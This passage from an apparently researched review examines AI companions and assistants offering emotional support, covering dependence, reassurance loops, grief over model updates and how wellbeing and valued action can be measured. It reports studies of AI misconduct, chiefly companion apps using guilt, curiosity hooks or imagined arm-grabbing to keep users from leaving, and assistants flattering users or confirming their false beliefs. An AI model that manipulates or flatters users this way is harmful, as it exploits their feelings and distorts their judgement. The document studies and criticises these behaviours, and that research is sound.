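Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, or that the companion would suffer alone. Others hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described grabbing the user by the arm. The audit does not establish whether the companies wrote these lines or the models learned them in training. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let users leave without such replies.

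De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When it replied with a polite farewell, people stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained much of this increase. Guilt-inducing and coercive lines also kept people longer. Anger at these lines helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer. Three-quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative line repeated that they wanted to leave.

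Tactics that keep users in a conversation longer can also make them less likely to return. In another experiment, people read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the companion begged the user not to leave and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm. A company that wants loyal subscribers has a reason to avoid these last two. But the hint about one more thing, which kept people longest, scored only 43, so the most effective tactic may not drive users away. These participants judged an imaginary app from a single exchange, though, and real customers might tire of the trick.

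The audit did not include general assistants, which may not need such tactics if nightly reassurance already brings people back.

### Whether newer models flatter less

Anthropic has made progress in reducing sycophancy, according to its own tests. In spring 2026, it found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships. People also challenged Claude's answers most often when discussing relationships. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those in which people challenged it and 9% of those in which they didn't. Anthropic based artificial training conversations on these challenges, then tested new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance.

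Other changes in the new model may have helped, and the grader was a version of Claude. The results also depend a lot on the test. In simulated conversations in late 2025, Anthropic found that its 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when continuing older conversations from partway through, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some of those conversations may have needed no correction. Anthropic, which had trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes excessively according to testers, attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* supports the idea that this trade-off exists. The study added users' wrong beliefs to factual questions and counted how often the original and warmer models changed a correct answer to match.

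Evidence from outside Anthropic is less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) tested romantic advice and found that models became more likely to endorse users' moral positions as conversations went on, though the increase was much smaller in Gemini 3 Flash than in GPT-5 Mini.

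Giving assistants memory may undo some of the progress. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An assistant that remembers the woman's account of the funeral may understand her better, but it may also be more inclined to take her side.

### Whether aiming at values avoids the problem

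A developer could ask users whether a reply helped them act on their values instead of whether it made them feel better. An assistant trained on the answers might learn to write: "You've always been the one who refuses to be treated badly. Staying home is you being true to that." This reply gives the woman the permission she asked for to stay away, by complimenting her character. She might well rate it higher than a question about what kind of sister she wants to be.

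Replacing her rating with an automated grader might not help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values and picked 20 that might lead a grader to reward flattery, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with graders told either to emphasise or to suppress these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The effect was small even though the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A written standard can still reward flattery if it favours support without specifying when support should include disagreement.

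Waiting a week before asking her would help less than the worked example suggests, because flattery can change the judgement the developer relies on. If the assistant has convinced her that she was in the right, she may sincerely report that staying home was true to her values. Counting actions has a similar weakness. People who talked to Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering AI reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, which was more self-focused.

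Supporters of helping people act on their values can answer that they don't judge a choice by whether it feels true to oneself. ACT therapists ask whether a person would make the same choice if she felt calm, or if nobody ever found out. These questions can show that she is flattering herself, but they work by making her doubt an answer she likes. Training an assistant on thumbs-up ratings therefore gives it little incentive to ask them.

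### Whether the fault lies in measuring too early

Supporters of the distress aim can argue that the fault lies in when feelings are measured, not in the aim itself. Someone who wants the woman to suffer less has good reason to care how she feels next month. If the later scores in the worked example measured relief from distress, the distress aim would favour B whenever w was above 0.375, without any appeal to her values. On this view, OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o was to reward people's immediate feelings about a reply and ignore what happened afterwards.

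The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives this defence some support. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. People felt better after talking to the flattering AI than after talking to the others. By the end, however, its users had no advantage in emotional wellbeing and were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). A developer who rewarded wellbeing after three weeks would have had no reason to choose the flattering AI.

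But that developer would also have had little reason to reject it, because wellbeing did not differ between the versions. Measuring later removes an incentive to flatter, but it may not create an incentive to be frank.

Aiming to reduce users' distress over the long term also doesn't rule out flattery that relieves it lastingly. If an assistant persuades the brother that his sister provoked him at the funeral, his guilt may lift for good, and the conversation would count as a success. The harm falls on his sister, whose distress isn't included in his scores.

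## Whether emotional support from assistants creates dependence

An assistant can keep someone's distress low for months by being available whenever it returns. A student who asks an assistant every night whether his girlfriend is about to leave him might score low on an anxiety questionnaire for as long as he can keep asking. The questionnaire wouldn't measure how he would cope on a night when he couldn't ask.

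### Reliance, attachment and dependence

People rely on an assistant when they regularly use it for something, such as calming down after work. They are attached to it when they feel a bond with it and would miss it. Neither is necessarily a problem. Dependence is reliance that persists or grows even though it no longer benefits the person, or that leaves them less able to manage without the assistant. A nurse who turns to an assistant for ten minutes of gentle conversation whenever she loses a patient relies on it, and if she grows fond of it, she is also attached to it. She would be dependent if, for example, she could no longer get to sleep without it.

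How much someone uses a chatbot doesn't show whether they depend on it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use a chatbot equally often may be enjoying a chat, looking for a little extra reassurance or relying on it to manage their emotions.

Researchers have started to measure users' emotional bonds with chatbots separately from any harm. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 emotionally engaged chatbot users, then tested a questionnaire on 673 people in China. The questionnaire covers how real the AI's care feels, anxiety about separation, emotional investment and romantic intimacy, and a high score does not count as either healthy or unhealthy. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, consider reliance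 excessive when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy.

### How reassurance feeds the need for more

Therapists who treat anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) are familiar with one way dependence can develop. People with OCD have intrusive doubts and feel driven to do something to relieve them. Suppose the student notices that his girlfriend's last message was shorter than usual, and he asks the assistant whether she is losing interest. It says she is probably tired, and within a minute he feels better.

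As with other kinds of avoidance, the relief makes him more likely to ask again the next time he has a doubt. It also keeps him from learning that the doubt would have faded without an answer, or that he could have put up with it. Twenty minutes later he remembers that she was irritable on Sunday. He hadn't told the assistant about that, so its answer no longer seems to count, and he asks again. Nobody can guarantee that she will stay, so every answer leaves room for another doubt, and he gets used to treating any doubt as a reason to ask.

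Therapists help people with OCD to tolerate doubt without asking for reassurance, and often agree with relatives that they will stop giving it. Friends tend to get tired of answering the same question, which limits how often someone can ask them. An assistant will keep answering at any hour, however often it is asked.

Most requests for comfort don't start this loop. Someone who asks once whether a doctor should look at a mole has a question that can be answered. A person may be caught in the loop if they ask again although nothing has changed, and the relief wears off sooner each time.

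This account is a good reason for caution with people who have anxiety disorders or OCD, but it doesn't show how many other users develop the same loop. The month-long trials described below are a poor test of it, because researchers had participants talk to the AI on a schedule rather than whenever they had doubts.

### Liking the AI less and wanting it more

The British trial by Kirk and colleagues tested a related idea from addiction research, that people can keep wanting something after they come to enjoy it less. The researchers modified Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, by adding a pattern to its internal activity to make it warmer and more personal, or subtracting the pattern to make it colder and more formal. The five settings ranged from −1 (the most relationship-avoiding) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Participants could not easily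 talk the model out of its setting, whereas they might have been able to if the researchers had used written instructions.

The researchers also randomly assigned the 2,028 participants to discuss either British policy or emotional topics, such as their health and relationships. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

"Liking" meant how engaging and likeable people found the AI after each conversation. On a 100-point scale, its ratings for being engaging fell 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions but rose 0.19 points for the relationship-avoiding ones. "Wanting" meant how strongly people agreed, at the end of each week, that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Agreement was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose about 2 points a week across all versions,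 and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. People also felt less and less understood by the AI.

Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

Liking fell while wanting rose in 23.0% of participants, a combination the researchers regard as a signal that dependence is forming. To show how much the AI's behaviour contributed, they calculated a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must have an exposure for one more of them to show the pattern (1 divided by the difference in risk). It was 23 for relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones, 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones, and 11 for both exposures compared with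 neither. Together with the published odds ratios, these numbers imply that about 25% of people with a relationship-seeking version showed the pattern, against 21% with a relationship-avoiding one. For both exposures compared with neither, the figures would be about 27% and 18%.

The 23.0% is a weak estimate of how many people were becoming dependent. "Wanting" was measured with a single question about sadness, and it rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. People can be sad that something is ending without craving it. The researchers also sorted people by the direction of change, so a tiny fall in liking could put someone in the group.

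The comparisons between versions are more reliable, because everyone faced the same ending. Another more reliable finding is that relationship-seeking versions raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.8 points out of 100. Emotional topics raised it by 7.5 points. When the study ended, participants could stay on without extra pay to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. But people often said goodbye to the coldest version too, so good manners may explain part of this.

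### What four weeks did to people's wellbeing

Growing attachment to an AI would be no cause for concern if people wanted more of it because it was doing them good. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of a friendlier AI brought no measurable benefit, but no measurable harm either. They combined participants' answers about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Between people who used relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals include zero.

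People who discussed emotional topics finished the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. This very small difference would be about 0.3 points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire if scores varied as much as they did in the Kai chatbot trial.

The gap could mean that the emotional conversations did harm or that the political ones did good. To find out, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session. Emotional health was 0.01 standard deviations higher after a month of emotional conversations, not a significant difference, and 0.09 higher after a month of political ones. They conclude that emotional conversations may take time away from more beneficial uses rather than cause direct harm.

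This comparison is less reliable than the rest of the trial because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. The printed figures for the political group also look wrong. The 95% confidence interval for its 0.09 gain runs from 0.08 to 0.25, but the estimate should be in the middle of the interval. The interval is probably wrong, since a gain of about 0.09 fits the other results, in which the emotional group gained 0.01 and finished 0.06 behind the political group.

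### Whether loneliness leads people to chatbots

People who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier, but that doesn't show that chatbots make them lonely. Loneliness may instead lead people to use chatbots more, which researchers call reverse causation. A man who moves to a new city after a divorce, for example, will probably talk to an assistant most in the weeks when he has nobody else. A survey would record him as a lonely heavy user even if the assistant had no effect on him or helped a little. A third factor, such as depression, could also cause both loneliness and heavy use.

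A trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

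Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from about 1 minute to 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't account for someone whose relationship ended in the second week, and who then talked to ChatGPT more and finished the month lonelier.

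The randomised comparison of topics gives little support to the idea that emotional conversations create dependence. People assigned personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but slightly less dependent on ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted both results for time spent talking, which the choice of topic also affected, so neither is a pure comparison of randomised groups. Participants in every group became a little less lonely on average, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the change could have been seasonal.

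Kirk and colleagues found the opposite effect of topic, with emotional conversations raising reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones. The two results may not conflict. The British trial measured reliance partly by asking whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice, and a debate about policy gives them little advice to act on. Fang and colleagues asked whether people felt distressed when apart from the chatbot and felt they needed it, which is closer to dependence.

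It is also hard to separate cause from effect in longer studies. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. People who used the app more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Those still heavily engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing.

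The researchers interpret this as displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with people. That is plausible, but they asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as wellbeing. Someone who became depressed during the year might instead have stopped seeing friends and then turned to the app. The estimated effect through lost contact was also tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of engagement. 63% of the original participants did not answer the second survey, although the researchers corrected for this as far as they could.

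Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers which found that each was associated with more of the other. The man in the new city might spend more evenings with the assistant after a lonely month, and those evenings could give him less reason to go out. Heavy use is therefore a sensible reason to ask someone how he is doing, but weak evidence that the assistant made him lonely.

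### Grief when a chatbot changes

When a company changes a chatbot that people have come to love, it can unintentionally test how attached they are. A study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, led by Julian De Freitas, examined two such changes. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor.

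*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. In the 30 days after each change, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts that expressed this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

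People who post on these forums are probably more attached than most users, and the words they use in posts don't establish a diagnosis. Some of the anger may also have been ordinary customer complaints about losing a feature. But interviews have produced similar accounts. Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 people recruited for their emotional connection to an AI. Of these, 33 described negative reactions when their AI was unavailable or lost its memory of them, and some called it profound grief.

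Grief of this kind is evidence of attachment but not of dependence, because people also grieve for friends they could manage without. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) distinguish between grief at losing an AI, psychological reliance on it for daily coping, and addiction-like use. They note that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support.

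De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can make people more resilient, and that the risk is their exposure to what the company does next. That risk applies to general assistants as well as companion apps. If the student relies on one model's way of calming him, an update could take it away overnight.

### The dispute over addiction

Some researchers describe heavy chatbot use as an addiction. Many use six signs from research on gambling and gaming: the activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, takes more and more time, causes distress when they stop, conflicts with the rest of their life, and draws them back after they quit. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports three patterns: escapist roleplay, pseudo-social companionship, and endless chains of questions. In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI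 chatbot?* (2026), one user reports physical stress and chest pain when not chatting.

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, want clinicians to apply a behavioural addiction framework to intensive chatbot use. They cite early clinical observations that such use may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. If they are right, clinicians who ask patients about alcohol and gambling should also ask about chatbot use.

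Critics reply that this evidence doesn't justify the label "AI addiction", which is not a clinical diagnosis. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* accepts that interviews and personal accounts show what people experience, but notes that they can't show how common the harm is or whether the AI caused it.

Researchers can easily find the six signs of addiction in ordinary affection. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 248,830 Reddit posts for them. In one post, a user who had sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito was blushing and distracted at work. The paper counts this as two of the signs, a changed mood and preoccupation with the chatbot. By that standard, most people in the first month of a romance would show both.

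Counts of risky behaviour in real conversations have a similar weakness. Nguyen and colleagues read 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and found behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of them and harm linked to the AI in 10.5%. But the two most frequent overreliance behaviours were sharing details of one's private life with the AI and treating it as a genuine companion. Compulsively returning to the AI appeared once, and saying one didn't need to talk to anyone else appeared five times. Many of the transcripts covered less than a day, however, which makes them poor evidence about compulsion.

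Existing questionnaires may also measure the wrong thing. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who considered themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales. They mostly described dependence as using chatbots constantly and handing over tasks they could once do themselves, and some felt their abilities were fading. They seldom used chatbots to manage their feelings, though a little more often than the others. A scale modelled on drug addiction could miss this kind of dependence and flag someone who merely enjoys talking to a chatbot.

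The critics of the label "addiction" have the better case, at least for now. Some people describe losing control of their use, and they need help whatever clinicians call it. But a month of nightly reassurance could leave the student less able to tolerate doubt, which would make him dependent even if he didn't meet any definition of addiction.

### What each aim implies

An assistant that aims to reduce distress over months has a strong reason to avoid the reassurance loop, because the loop would give the student more doubts in the long run. The aim gives a less clear answer if depending on the assistant keeps his distress low. Suppose he talks to it every night for years, always feels better and never has to go without it. By that measure, the assistant has succeeded. People who favour this aim could object that his calm is fragile, because it depends on a product that its maker may change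 or withdraw. That objection is good only to the extent that such a change or withdrawal is likely.

An assistant that aims to help users act on their values would ask what a user's nightly conversations with it replace. If a man wants to be a relaxed and trusting partner, spending an hour analysing his girlfriend's messages takes him away from that, even if he feels calm afterwards. The same hour could serve the values of a woman who looks after her disabled son all day, because she might use it to recover so that she can be patient with him in the morning. If she approves of this after thinking it over, the aim of helping her act on her values gives the assistant no reason to discourage her.

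Dependence can also go unnoticed under this aim. The carer might seem to be succeeding because she does everything that matters to her with the assistant's help, then be unable to cope in the first week without it.

Neither of the month-long trials compared the two aims. Kirk and colleagues varied how warm and personal the AI was, but a warm assistant could either help someone face a feared conversation or simply offer reassurance, and so could a cold one. A direct test would randomly assign people who often seek support to an assistant with one aim or the other, then withdraw it for a couple of weeks and compare how well the groups coped.

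### Whether coaching creates its own dependence

Helping users act on their values may not make them more independent, though some people who favor this approach assume it does. Suppose the woman with the wedding invitation goes, sits near the aisle and is glad she went. In the spring her brother invites her to a christening, and she asks the assistant what kind of sister she wants to be this time. By summer she is checking her texts to him with the assistant before she sends them, and although each text may reflect her values, she no longer trusts herself to know what they are.

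Helping users act on their values can also create a reassurance loop. "Is this really what I value?" is no easier to settle than "Does my partner still love me?", and an anxious user can ask it every night. The assistant's questions would then give the same brief relief as a soothing answer. The questions might be harder to give up, because answering them would feel like personal growth.

Agarwal and colleagues provide some evidence for this worry. They sorted the AI companions that people described on Reddit into ten roles, including friend, romantic partner and coach. Users praised the coaches for practical help and personal growth, but a language model used to analyze the posts found signs of disruption to daily life in 25% of interactions with coaches, a higher rate than for romantic partners. Its labels matched human labels about 80% of the time. People whose lives are already in disorder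 may be the most likely to want a coach, so the figure doesn't show that coaching caused the disruption.

Nguyen and colleagues found clearer examples of this risk. In 13 of the conversations they read, users let the AI make emotionally important judgements for them, such as whether they were overthinking a problem in a relationship. Reassurance and coaching can both encourage this, but coaching may do so more often because it invites people to bring their decisions to the assistant.

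Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) offers a standard for judging dependence, since its therapists want clients to make a habit of acting on their values. If a user can act on her values only after consulting the assistant, the coaching has not yet worked. A coach applying this standard would want her to make more and more decisions before discussing them.

### Tapering support

Therapists plan for the end of treatment. They often space out the last sessions, review what the client has learned and agree with the client on what to do if the problem returns. A general assistant's support has no planned ending, so it ends only when the user gradually stops using it, the company changes the product or something goes wrong.

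Kelly and colleagues propose that AI mental health tools should "scaffold then fade", giving plenty of structure at first and gradually handing responsibility to the user. For the student, the assistant could start by explaining the loop and asking whether he wants help getting out of it. If he agrees, it might answer his question once each evening and then, when he asks again, remind him that nothing has changed and suggest that he wait 15 minutes. The next week he could wait an hour. Later, he could write down the doubt and look at it in the morning instead of asking. The assistant should stay friendly and keep talking with him throughout, because the aim is to withdraw only the answers.

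Coaching could fade in a similar way. At first, the assistant asks the woman what matters to her. After a few conversations, it could ask for her own answer before commenting. Eventually, she might come to the assistant only with decisions she finds unusually hard.

An assistant has to shift emotional support to other people gradually, and the user has to know about it. In one of the posts that Agarwal and colleagues collected, a user told an AI companion some good news, as usual, and it replied that the user also needed to meet real people and tell them about it. The advice was reasonable, but it shocked the user because it came without warning.

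Kelly and colleagues also suggest letting users control the pace, giving them plenty of notice before a service ends, and offering them a summary of what they have learned and planned. They recommend ACT for people who are trying to rely less on an AI, because it teaches them to notice an urge without acting on it, much as it helps people with addictions tolerate cravings. These proposals draw on human therapy and older digital programmes, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that planning for the end makes AI support more effective. Announcing an end date could make people less willing to engage, although time-limited therapies have lower dropout rates than open-ended ones.

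Tapering would also be wrong for many people. The nurse doesn't need to give up ten minutes of conversation that she finds helpful, any more than she would need to give up a diary. Kelly and colleagues themselves think that some form of continuing access may be better than even a well-planned ending. The man in the new city might lose his only regular conversation if the assistant cut back before he had found anything else. The assistant could keep talking to him every evening while it helps him find a divorce group, and start to cut back only once he has been going for a few weeks and has someone there to ring.

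## How each aim could be measured and audited

An assistant that hands responsibility back to its users should leave them coping better a few months later. To check this, its developer has to choose something to measure. The choice matters beyond the audit because developers tend to train towards whatever they measure, and every measure of either aim can improve without helping users.

### Measuring relief

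The quickest way to measure distress is to have people rate it before and after a conversation. The woman with the wedding invitation might rate hers at 80 out of 100 when she starts writing and 45 when she stops. But people tend to write at their worst moments, so she might have felt somewhat better after half an hour without the assistant. To find out how much of the drop the assistant caused, researchers could randomly assign some people to wait half an hour before chatting and have them rate their distress before and after the wait.

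An assistant can produce a large fall in her rating by telling her that she owes her brother nothing. A developer can make the measured fall larger by asking for the second rating right after a compliment, or by collecting it only from people who finish the conversation, since anyone the assistant upset has probably left.

Symptom questionnaires such as the GAD-7, filled in weeks later, are harder to influence with a kind word, but timing matters. The GAD-7 covers the past two weeks, so if she fills it in on the Wednesday after the wedding, her answers will mostly describe the dread before it. She should first fill it in at least two weeks after the wedding, then again at three months to show whether any relief has lasted.

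These later scores can mislead too, because avoidance or nightly reassurance can keep them low. Missing answers can also make a product look better than it is. Suppose 100 people start with a score of 10. Seventy improve to 8 and return the questionnaire, while 30 worsen to 13 and stop replying. The developer sees an average improvement of 2 points, but the average across all 100 people is 0.5 ((70 × 2 − 30 × 3) ÷ 100).

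### The Valued Living Questionnaire

Psychologists have much less experience measuring valued action than measuring emotions. *Development of the Valuing Questionnaire (VQ)* (Smout, Davies and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 60 randomised trials of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), none of which had used a dedicated measure of valued action.

An early attempt came from Wilson, Sandoz and colleagues, in *The Valued Living Questionnaire*. People rate the importance of ten areas of life from 1 to 10. They then rate, on the same scale, how consistently they have lived by their values in each area over the past week. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score for each area, and the mean of the ten products is the overall score, which can run from 1 to 100. The woman might answer like this in a week when she is ignoring her family's calls:

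| Area of life | Importance | Consistency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (other than partner and children) | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Partner | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| Parenting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Friendship | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| Work | 8 | 9 | 72 |
| Education | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Recreation | 8 | 7 | 56 |
| Spirituality | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Citizenship | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Physical self-care | 9 | 7 | 63 |

The products add up to 472, so her overall score is 47.2. The 57 students in the first study by Wilson and colleagues averaged 59.5, with a standard deviation of 14.1.

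Suppose she goes to the wedding and her consistency rating for family rises from 3 to 8. The product for family rises from 27 to 72, but her overall score rises by only 4.5 points, about a third of a standard deviation, even though going may be the most important thing she does all year. An auditor checking whether the assistant helped her with her brother would learn more from the family row than from the overall score.

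The overall score also penalises people who care deeply about a few things. Someone who rates five areas 10 for both importance and consistency, and the other five 1 for both, scores 50.5, which is below the student average. Statistical evidence also counts against combining the ratings. Using a sample of Black Americans, *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Valued Living Questionnaire* (2012) could not fit a model in which the products reflected a single underlying quality, and went on to test importance and consistency as separate scales.

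An assistant could raise the woman's score without helping her. If it persuades her that staying home was true to herself, she may rate her consistency with family as 8 and gain the same 4.5 points. A questionnaire for people with chronic pain, described by Smout and colleagues, instead subtracts success from importance, so a smaller gap is better. An assistant could close that gap by persuading her that family matters less than she thought.

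A good conversation might lower her score. Wilson and colleagues have seen clients begin therapy with high ratings, lower them as they notice how far they fall short of their values, and raise them again as they improve. A developer who checked scores after a week could therefore reject an assistant that was helping people be more honest with themselves. Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that people can easily adjust their answers to make a good impression.

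### The Valuing Questionnaire

Smout and colleagues wrote a shorter questionnaire with ten statements about the past week, which people rate from 0 ("not at all true") to 6 ("completely true"). Five statements form a Progress scale and five an Obstruction scale, each with a maximum of 30. One of the Obstruction statements is "When things didn't go according to plan, I gave up easily". Progress averaged 17.2 among 630 students and 12.8 among people attending their first appointment at an anxiety and depression clinic. Obstruction averaged 12.1 among the students and 18.9 in the clinic group.

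One Progress statement, "I worked toward my goals even if I didn't feel motivated to", fits the values aim closely. Others are closer to mood, such as "I was proud about how I lived my life". Among the students, Progress scores correlated at 0.70 with positive emotion, so the two shared about half their variation (0.70² = 0.49). An assistant that only cheered the woman up might therefore appear to have helped her act on her values. The questionnaire still helped predict people's sense of purpose after Smout and colleagues controlled for mood, but they had not yet shown that its scores could change independently of mood.

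They also tried to measure whether people had chosen their values freely, but failed. Respondents seemed to read statements about ignoring social expectations as showing disregard for other people. Without that measure, someone who spent the week doing what her mother wanted could score well.

### Following up on one chosen step

Researchers could instead follow a single decision. At the end of the conversation, the woman writes down what she has decided to do, why, and how much it matters to her. She might decide to attend the ceremony, or to tell her brother honestly that she isn't coming. A week after the wedding, someone independent of the developer asks whether she did it, and three months later they ask whether she would make the same choice again. Staying home counts as a success if she chose it and still endorses it.

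A developer could game this measure by steering people towards easy steps, since nearly everyone who plans to "think about texting him" will manage it. Independent raters could therefore score the difficulty of each step without knowing which assistant the person had used. Flattery could still bias her later approval. The reasons she gives may help reveal this. So may another questionnaire that Smout and colleagues describe, in which people rate how far they hold each value to win approval or avoid unwanted emotions. With her permission, researchers could also ask her aunt how the family is getting along, since her own answers don't cover harm to other people.

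The same follow-up would suit people who think users should choose the aim. Those who want assistants to stay out of the role would instead check whether the user contacted the person or service the assistant suggested.

### Risks in 1.5 million conversations

Few developers follow up like this, but they do have transcripts. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often an assistant leaves people with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion rather than distortion itself. They rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe:

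| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant lets a minor error pass | It validates a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgements | The user sometimes asks for its opinion on values | The user regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Actions | The user asks for advice but keeps control | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

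In the wedding conversation, the assistant could distort the woman's beliefs if it assured her that her brother despised her. It could replace her judgement with its own if it ruled on whether she was a good sister. It could distort her actions if it wrote the flu text and she sent it unchanged.

This scheme comes close to measuring the values aim, because an assistant gets the best rating on value judgements when it helps users clarify their own values. Someone who favours the distress aim could object that a tired person who wants a direct answer loses nothing by getting one. The researchers themselves say that deferring to an assistant is not always harmful.

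One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, and a stronger one rated the rest. The most common severe kind of distortion was potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development.

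The assistant agreed too readily with what users already believed more often than it invented falsehoods, which was rare. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. The main risk to people's actions came from complete scripts, especially for messages to partners and relatives. Some users sent these messages and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chat to report that its advice went badly.

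Two of the four authors, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude models did the rating. The researchers published their instructions so that others could repeat the analysis on different assistants, but outsiders cannot check the original conversations. The human checks were also fairly loose. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a person's, but this measure counts a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one as agreement.

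### What users and preference models reward

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But approval was well below average where there were signs, often including regret, that users' actions or value judgements had been distorted. Ratings may therefore reveal harm only once the user has noticed it. The comparison does not show that the risky replies caused the higher approval, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated safer ones.

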